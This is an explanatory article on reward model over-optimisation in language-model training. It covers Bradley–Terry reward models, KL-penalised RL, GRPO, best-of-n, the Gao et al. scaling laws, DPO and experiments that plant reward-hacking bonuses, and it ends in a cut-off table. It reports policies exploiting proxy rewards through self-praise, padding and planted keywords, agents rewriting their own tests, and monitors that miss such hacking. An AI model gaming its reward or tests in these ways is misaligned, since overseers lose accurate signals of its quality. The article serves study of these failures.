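# Reward model over-optimisation and the exploitation of coarse reward estimates

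## Reward models and over-optimisation

Reward model over-optimisation occurs when a developer trains a language model to score highly on an automatic measure of quality, and the score keeps rising after the model's answers stop improving or get worse. Part of the cause may be how the measure assigns scores. It may give the same score to a barely adequate answer and an excellent one, score equally good answers differently, or give isolated high scores that the quality of the answers doesn't explain. Researchers disagree about whether the harm comes from scores that are too coarse or too fine.

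### From comparisons to a score

The standard setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT. It starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. This model is the starting policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers train it further because people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct example to copy (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They sample several responses to the same prompt and ask annotators to compare them. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, an annotator compared two models' answers to a question about who the South African president is. One model answered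 "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change.

Such a label records a choice and nothing else. To turn many choices into a score, developers train a reward model, usually by taking a language model, removing its output layer and adding a small component that produces one number for each prompt and response. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, links the numbers to the choices. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

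P(annotator prefers a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88% and a lead of 4 about 98%. Training adjusts the reward model so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the log loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.69 when the two responses tie, 0.13 when the chosen one leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

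The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every response's score doesn't change the result, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

### From a score to a policy

The developer now trains the policy to earn a high score. With nothing to hold it back, the policy can drift far from where it started and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance:

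maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the policy π, π₀ is the starting policy, and E is the average over prompts and sampled responses. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the same samples. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and large when π often produces text that π₀ would almost never produce. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

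This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few steps. Write the KL term as an average log ratio and divide the whole objective by −β. The task is now to minimise the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. Apart from a term that does not depend on π, that average is itself a KL divergence, between π and a reweighted copy of π₀. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is the reweighted copy:

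π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling to make the probabilities sum to one.

Under the formula, differences in score directly affect how often the best policy produces each response. If π₀ produces two responses equally often and they score the same, the best policy also produces them equally often, even if one is far better. If one instead scores 0.5 higher and β is 0.1, the best policy produces it about 148 times as often as the other (e⁵), whether the difference reflects quality or a quirk of the reward model.

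In practice, algorithms only approach this solution. They sample responses, score them, and raise the probability of those that did better than some baseline while lowering the rest. The margin over the baseline is the response's advantage, and it sets the direction and size of the update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced for training on mathematics, takes its baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. For a group of responses with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

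A_i = (r_i − mean) / std,

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Suppose the policy attempts a maths problem four times, and a checker pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four fail, or all four succeed, every score equals the mean and the prompt contributes no reward signal at all.

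The division gives a group whose scores barely differ advantages as large as those of a group whose scores differ widely. Lambert describes the resulting bias towards prompts that nearly every response passes or nearly every response fails. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for this reason. But according to Lambert, hard prompts on which a single attempt succeeded then count for less, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

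Best-of-n sampling optimises against the same score without training the policy. The developer samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The divergence is 0.64 for the best of 4 responses and only 5.9 for the best of 1,000, so best-of-n sampling stays fairly close to the starting policy even when n is very large.

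### Where score and quality part

The score in all these procedures is a proxy reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) formally distinguishes it from the ground-truth reward, which would define exactly what the developer wants but in many cases can't be specified. Developers train on the proxy instead, assuming that raising it also raises the ground-truth reward.

Testing that premise requires a better measure of quality, called the gold reward, that is kept out of training. Because such experiments need a great many labels, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. This makes the gold reward easy to compute for any response, but "gold" is a relative term here because a reward model of that size also has faults.

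Over-optimisation is the phase in which further optimisation raises the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward rise and then decline, and some runs in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) show the same pattern. The general rule is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

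Over-optimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, as Lambert explains, the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score no longer tracks what people want. Testing on fresh prompts, the usual guard against overfitting, therefore doesn't reveal over-optimisation if the same reward model marks the answers. Overfitting can still contribute to over-optimisation, because a reward model that overfitted its preference data is a worse proxy for what people want.

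Reward hacking is a broader term than over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies it whenever a model maximises the proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended objective, and lists over-optimisation as a closely related term. The survey covers behaviour ranging from padded and flattering answers to coding agents that rewrite the tests their reward depends on. An agent that edits its tests has hacked its reward, but the shape of the reward mattered little, since a finer or smoother score would have been just as easy to forge. Over-optimisation is a matter of degree. It appears as a gap between the curves for the proxy and the intended objective, and it need not involve any trick that an observer would recognise.

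### Thresholds, plateaus and narrow peaks

A proxy's scores for all possible responses to one prompt form a landscape in which similar responses lie close together and height represents the score. If the proxy were perfect, height would follow true quality everywhere, but real proxies distort the landscape. A threshold is a cliff where the reward jumps, as between fail and pass. A plateau is a set of responses that receive the same or nearly the same reward however much they differ in quality. A narrow peak is a small set of responses that score far above similar ones without being better.

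Verma (2026) uses much the same picture in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models. The book describes a pass/fail reward as two plateaus with a cliff between them, and a continuous reward as a ramp.

The landscape is only a loose analogy. Responses have no natural arrangement in space, and algorithms such as GRPO use the scores of sampled responses without measuring the slope of the reward. A plateau therefore stalls learning when all the samples for a prompt get the same score, and a narrow peak does no harm until a response on it is sampled.

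### Smoothness and coarseness

Coarseness is easy to confuse with smoothness. A reward is coarse if it has few possible scores, and smooth if similar responses get similar scores. A pass/fail check has two possible scores, which is about as coarse as a useful reward can be. Its score is constant except at the boundary between failing and passing, where a tiny edit can move a response from 0 to 1.

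A trained reward model is at the fine-grained end of the scale, because its continuous output places practically every response above or below every other. Its scores can still be very rough. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah the men's doubles, so both names are correct. Skywork V1, one of the leading reward models examined, scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3, below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 18-point gap between Djokovic and Farah implies near certainty that annotators would prefer the Djokovic response, even though the two responses differ by little more than a name.

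Adding distinct scores does not by itself make a reward smoother. Removing them by rounding a reward model's output into a few wide bands would give many similar responses the same score, but it would also create a new sudden jump in score at the edge of each band.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that the optimal policy can change abruptly even when the reward varies continuously. This happens when several choices are tied, or nearly tied, for best, so that a tiny change in the reward decides between them. Including a bonus in the objective for keeping the policy's choices random removes the instability but lowers the reward somewhat.

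Practical advice differs on whether rewards should be smooth. Verma prefers continuous rewards because they give responses of different quality different scores, which the policy can learn from. But Verma adds that the measure should coincide with the goal, since a policy can score higher on a smooth proxy without getting any closer to what the developer wanted. Reinforcement learning is a strong optimiser, and Lambert thinks it is more likely to exploit a reward function that forms a smooth surface.

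*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses "smoothness" in a narrower sense, to mean that the running score within a single response should change little from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next unless the new token adds real information.

### Judges, rubrics and checkers

Developers now take proxy rewards from AI judges, rubrics and rule-based checkers as well as from trained reward models. One reason is cost. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased.

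An AI judge is a language model that reads a response and grades it, often with a whole number, so the reward changes in steps. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) makes the reward nearly continuous with the same judge by replacing the printed grade with an average of the possible grades, each weighted by the probability the judge assigned to it. A printed 4 might become 3.842. This matters most when the judge assigns similar probabilities to two neighbouring grades, such as 3 and 4, because it would otherwise have to print one of them.

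A rubric reward is a weighted sum of criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. Lambert reproduces a ten-criterion rubric for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Some criteria are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period), and others are general principles such as clear organisation. With equal weights, ten criteria allow only eleven totals, and a policy may learn to meet each criterion without writing a better answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off in how finely to divide the criteria. Denser rewards speed up learning but can miss a response's overall quality, while sparser rewards capture that quality but slow learning down.

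Rule-based checkers run a program's unit tests or compare a final answer with the known solution, and most of them return pass or fail. Some tasks allow a graded score. For instance, when a model has to mark an object in an image, the checker can base the reward on how much the predicted box overlaps the correct one. Verma favours this measure because the overlap is itself the goal. A checker that tests only the final answer gives many different responses the same reward. Wang and colleagues observe that it cannot distinguish careful reasoning from a lucky guess with an invented justification.

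## Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward

Researchers still measure over-optimisation much as Gao and colleagues did in 2022, with a large reward model standing in for human judges.

### The gold-model experiment

In each pair of responses, the researchers mark the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They train the proxies on these labels, optimise a policy against each proxy, and score the policy's responses with both the proxy and the gold model. Because every label comes from the gold model, any lasting disagreement between the two scores is an error in the proxy.

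Gao and colleagues used proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6 billion. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that making the gold model larger imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. Gao and colleagues' models all belonged to the GPT-3 family, which is now very old. The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

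The labels were coarse, because a pair that the gold model scored almost equally got the same kind of label as a pair it scored far apart. This left the proxies' score differences badly calibrated, and the researchers had to rescale them afterwards. They also tried drawing labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier.

One question from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The tornado answer may lie on a narrow peak in the proxy reward, but confirming that would require scoring near-identical answers. Scores for a single question zigzag as n grows, and the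 smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

### Two fitted laws

The laws describe the average gold reward R as a function of how far the policy has moved. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, d = √KL, as the distance. They found

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

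The constants a and b are positive, and their values depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it.

The peak of the best-of-n law follows from setting the slope, a − 2b·d, to zero. This gives d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). At twice that distance, d = a/b, the whole gain has gone. Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.25, values invented for illustration. The gold reward then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4. With the formula for best-of-n's divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, the law gives these values:

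| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples, and the decline is slow. Losing the entire gain would take a divergence of 16, or about 24 million samples per prompt.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b times d. It falls to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

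The researchers chose both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted well. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be correct near the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence, both to raise the gold reward and to reach the point where it declined. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last, and some of the resulting change in the policy may be unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike,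 though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for best-of-n's divergence is an upper bound rather than an exact value. The formula is accurate when no two responses tie and the starting policy is unlikely to produce the same response twice among the n samples. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one worth 1 and the other 0. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n samples are bad, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. Even if the policy always returned the good response, the divergence would be only log 2, or 0.69, whereas the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000.

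The same limit applies to a pass/fail reward over many different responses if half of them pass and the developer picks at random among those that do. Once the samples almost certainly include a passing response, drawing more no longer changes the policy. A plateau at the top of the reward therefore limits how far best-of-n can move the policy. A continuous reward model has no such plateau, so drawing more samples can always produce a response with a slightly higher score.

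### What moves the peak

Over-optimisation was less severe with larger proxies. In the best-of-n runs, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In the reinforcement learning runs, the constant a hardly changed, so nearly all the benefit of size came from a smaller b. With a = 1, for example, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.4 to 1.8. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy that has learned to score longer answers higher may keep doing so after extra length has stopped improving them.

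More data also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whether that loss was achieved with a larger proxy or more data.

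Policy size made little difference to over-optimisation. A policy of 6 billion parameters started out better than one of 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This is surprising because a stronger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's faults sooner. However, the comparison covered only two sizes.

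The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, did not improve the trade-off between gold reward and divergence. Runs with different penalties all followed the same curve, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle earlier on it, much as early stopping would have. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments, though they warn that the result may depend heavily on training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how much the policy changes at each step, which slowed its drift even without the penalty.

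Collecting fresh labels during training should help more. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning law predicts an extra gold reward of b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. The prediction can't hold for an unlimited number of stages, and the researchers did not test it.

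### The same curve without a separate reward model

A separate reward model isn't necessary for over-optimisation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy straight from the comparisons. It starts from the formula for the best policy, π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β), and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. This leaves a loss on the policy's own probabilities, and the policy serves as its own reward model.

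Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Runs that allowed a large divergence often did best after only a quarter of the training data.

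The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, hardly did so at all. This is compatible with the earlier finding that policy size matters little, because under DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are more resistant to over-optimisation.

The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, essentially the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the formula for it.

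Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons covering only a tiny fraction of all possible responses. Many policies therefore fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour responses nobody has judged. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. A policy that splits its answers evenly between the first two minimises the DPO loss, but so does one that always gives the third. They also found that, among models of the same size, accuracy at predicting which response annotators preferred had no clear relationship with the policy's win rate.

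### How much optimisation the data can support

Because Gao and colleagues found no clean law for data, a developer could not read off how far to optimise with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

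√(min{log M, K}).

Their theoretical model gives every possible response a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The labels cover M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. Under these assumptions no policy can gain more, on average, than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

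The proof has two halves. The first concerns divergence. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the reward R of its choice is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. A general inequality states that the average of any quantity f under a new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Setting f = t·(R − μ), for any positive t, gives

gain ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2.

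The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses. The labels give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields an average reward of μ. At best, a policy gets the highest reward among the compared responses that suit the prompt, and there are on average at most 2pM of these. The limit follows because the highest of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

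Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses ranks them completely. When M and K are large, a policy that chooses the highest-ranked suitable response achieves a gain within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling.

The returns to data are small. With σ = 1 and p = 1, the data ceiling is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by 37%. The theory suggests letting the divergence grow in line with log(pM). Beyond that point, the comparisons can't support any further gain, and the policy risks over-optimising.

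The theory predicts a ceiling on the gold reward but not the fall that follows. In the construction that approaches the ceiling, the proxy is the expected gold reward given the labels, so the proxy and the gold reward rise together on average and over-optimisation can't occur. The fall must therefore come from proxies that make worse use of their data.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. They also reweighted the same responses by the exponential of the proxy score, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

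The gains clearly grew much more slowly than M or √M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with best-of-n, R², the share of variation that a curve explains, was 0.57 for M and 0.80 for √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is much weaker. For the same proxy, R² was 0.992 for √(log M) and 0.990 for log M, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). Neither of these two differences was statistically significant, but √(log M) fitted the two larger proxies significantly better when the labels were free of noise.

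These curves are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, because √(log M) is almost linear in log M over that range. If the two curves meet at both ends, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. The experiments also involved no human labels and no actual policy training, so the recommended divergence has not yet been tested in a real training run.

### Planting a known fault

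These curves show how much quality a policy loses, but not which fault in the proxy caused the loss. An ordinary reward model or AI judge has many faults at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by planting a fault of their own. In their test environment, called CHERRL, an AI judge first grades a response against a rubric, which gives the clean score. A second judge looks for one chosen feature, and the policy trains on

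proxy reward = clean score + α · b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The planted bonus is a threshold. It pays the same amount for any response with the feature and nothing for the rest.

The researchers tried four features: particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the response itself, and a fixed format. They used GRPO with α = 0.5 to train a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks, instruction following (VerInstruct) and health questions (HealthBench). In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the proxy reward climbed while the clean score stalled or fell. The policy never learned to exploit the warm closing on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find them in the time available.

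Wang, Hao and colleagues date the onset of hacking by finding the first training step where two smoothed measurements both pass their thresholds: the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring responses that contain the feature. They repeat this with twelve combinations of thresholds, take the most common result as the onset, and report the earliest and latest as a range. They also calculate an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in responses that did the task well.

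| Tasks and planted feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

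Within each set of tasks, hacking began later when the odds ratio was lower. This may be because a feature common in good responses spreads along with them, while one common in poor responses is slowed by their low scores. Six runs are too few to be sure.

A larger bonus made the onset earlier. For particular words on HealthBench, the onset moved from step 133 to 91 to 70 as α rose from 0.3 to 0.5 to 1. But a larger bonus did not always make the feature spread faster afterwards. The fixed format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses at every value of α. This format was hard for the model to produce, and even when told to use it, the model succeeded in only 66% of attempts.

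The onset marks the spread of the feature rather than the start of a decline in quality. The gap between the two rewards is the planted bonus, so an average gap of 0.1 means that a fifth of all responses earned it. The researchers used other tests to measure quality. On HealthBench, training on the clean score raised the model's result from 42.8 to 47.4. From the same starting point, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the result to 36.1, while training with the bonus for particular words raised it to 44.4. A policy can thus exploit a proxy and still improve, though less than it could have.

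Knowing when reward hacking began also lets researchers test detection methods. An AI agent that searched the training logs for suspicious changes found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when it began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined sampled steps one at a time, missed the hacking in three of them.

### What a gold model cannot show

A gold-model experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Even human labels sometimes differ from what people want, because annotators sometimes choose a response that only looks right.

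The riddle about holes and water is a small example of the problem. With 30,000 samples, the answer the proxy scored highest was a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge", so the extra optimisation counted as an improvement by the gold reward.

Errors that the proxy shares with the gold model are especially hard to detect. If the gold model overrates long answers, a proxy trained on its labels learns to do the same. The policy then learns to pad its answers and both scores rise, so the experiment records an improvement. Such experiments may therefore understate over-optimisation.

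Using a different model as the gold standard doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined language models that grade other models' answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with a cheaper and faster kind of grading model. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such grader, and the overlap persisted with a grader from a second vendor. Some of these apparent errors may reflect unclear rubrics or disagreement among the human raters. Statistical corrections don't easily solve the problem either, because methods that estimate accuracy from agreement between models typically assume independent errors, as *Decomposing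 and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out.

CHERRL has the same weakness in a milder form. The planted fault is known exactly, but the clean score comes from an AI judge that has its own faults, and the same model serves as both the clean judge and the one with the planted fault. The researchers checked the clean score by hand at 24 sampled training steps and found an average difference of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the clean score is reasonably accurate for typical responses, but a sample this small could easily miss a rare kind of response that the judge badly overrates.

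A gold model can also hide over-optimisation if its labels are too consistent. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, compared three sources of labels: crowdworkers, GPT-4 with a single prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of their labels flipped at random. Policies trained on each source's labels were then judged by the same kind of annotator. With the crowdworkers and the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With single-prompt GPT-4 they never fell, even though its labels matched the majority of human annotators about as often as another human's did. A developer relying on it would have optimised for too long, and would have ranked best-of-1,024 well above reinforcement learning, whereas the crowdworkers preferred reinforcement learning.

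The likely explanation in *AlpacaFarm* is that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, with more errors to exploit. Inconsistent labels can't be the only cause, since Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation with perfectly consistent labels and proxies much smaller than the gold model. The crowdworker results show that the rise and fall also happens when people supply the labels and judge the answers.

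## Where flat regions, jumps and false peaks in a reward model come from

Plateaus, jumps and narrow peaks in a proxy reward come from the loss that trains the reward model, the choice of responses that annotators compared, and the scale on which a judge or checker scores responses. Other sources matter only once the policy writes responses unlike any in the training comparisons.

### What a comparison teaches

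Let D be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, r(chosen) − r(rejected). The loss on the pair is −log σ(D), and its slope is

d/dD [−log σ(D)] = −(1 − σ(D)) = −σ(−D).

The size of this slope, σ(−D), determines how strongly training pushes the two scores apart. It is 0.88 when the chosen response trails by 2, 0.5 when the two tie, 0.12 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 0.007 when it leads by 5. Training therefore pushes about 75 times harder on a tied pair than on a pair with a lead of 5.

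That is reasonable if the only aim is to rank responses correctly, but policy training also uses the size of the gaps between their scores. Suppose annotators compare an adequate answer and an excellent answer with the same terrible one, but never with each other. Once both score 5 higher than the terrible answer, these comparisons hardly affect their scores, and the excellent answer may end up with the same score as the adequate one or a lower one. The loss is flat here, whether or not the reward is. Many different scores fit the labels almost equally well, and which ones the model learns depends on its starting point and on what it learned from other pairs.

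Collecting more labels is a slow way to measure large differences in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 7 wins 99.9%. Annotators would have to compare the same two responses many hundreds of times to tell these differences apart.

The comparison loss also has little effect on pairs of very similar responses, as Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts*. A reward model's last layer turns each response into a vector h, and the score is w·h + b, where w and b are learned. The constant b cancels in the gap between two scores, so the gradient of the loss with respect to w has the size

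σ(−D) · ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖.

The second factor is the distance between the two vectors. Two programs that differ in a single fatal line may have almost the same vector. The gradient is then tiny even if the reward model scores the broken program higher, and its scores stay nearly flat where quality drops sharply.

Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly equal values of D and found that the gradient still grew with distance. The reasoning pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. Dividing each pair's loss by its distance, relative to a running average, improved the reward models, with gains of over 5% on the reasoning pairs.

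Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar vectors, however, as Skywork V1's 18-point gap between two correct Wimbledon answers shows.

### A lucky win

Scarce data can produce a narrow peak of unlimited height. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) demonstrates this with three responses. Response 1 has a true reward of 1, and the other two have a true reward of 0. Annotators compare response 1 with response 2 a thousand times, but with response 3 only once. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, response 3 has a 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, probability of winning that single comparison.

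Suppose it does win. If response 1 beat response 2 in a of their comparisons and lost in b, the log-likelihood of the data is

a · log σ(r₁ − r₂) + b · log σ(r₂ − r₁) + log σ(r₃ − r₁).

The first two terms determine the gap between r₁ and r₂. Their sum is largest when σ(r₁ − r₂) = a/(a + b), which is about 0.73, so the estimated gap is close to the true value of 1. The score r₃ appears only in the last term, whose slope with respect to r₃ is σ(r₁ − r₃). This slope is positive for every value of r₃, so raising r₃ always makes the data more probable, and its maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

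The formula for the best policy, π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β), then puts all the probability on response 3 at any value of β, so the policy's true reward is 0 when 1 was available. If response 3 had lost instead, its estimated score would have been minus infinity. That error would have been just as large but would have done no harm here, because response 1 would still have ranked first.

The thousand other comparisons don't help because they contain no information about response 3. With unlimited comparisons of every pair, the estimates would converge to the true rewards. But a developer who samples two responses per prompt gets one comparison for each response, so half the responses in the data have never lost a comparison.

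In practice, reward models assign finite scores. The same parameters score every response, so training can't easily raise one score in isolation. The gradient also shrinks as the preferred response's lead over the rejected one grows, so the lead grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of training steps. Developers usually stop training early too, often after a single pass through the data.

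To explain why stopping early helps, Zhu and colleagues analyse one training step that starts from equal scores. After that step, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, response 1 has about 731 wins and 270 losses, a balance of 461, while response 3 has a balance of 1, so the false peak disappears. But scores now depend on how often annotators saw a response. A response that won 9 of its 10 comparisons has a balance of 8 and ranks below one that won 520 of 1,000, which has a balance of 40.

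The researchers call such uneven coverage the root cause of over-optimisation. Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, gradually replaces the labels with the reward model's own predictions. They concede that bias in the preference data may also contribute. Chance can't fully explain the problem, because a reward model can go wrong even with unlimited data.

### Scales with few steps

A reward model trained on comparisons has no maximum score, whereas checkers, AI judges and rubrics have one, which limits how high they can score a bad response. But they also give the same reward to every response with the same mark, so a five-point grade has five plateaus with four jumps between them.

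Judges often use only part of the scale. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, measured how often two AI judges gave machine translations the highest possible mark. The judges scored each translation either alone or together with other translations of the same text. The ranges cover seven test sets.

| Judge | Top marks, scored alone | Top marks, scored together |
|---|---|---|
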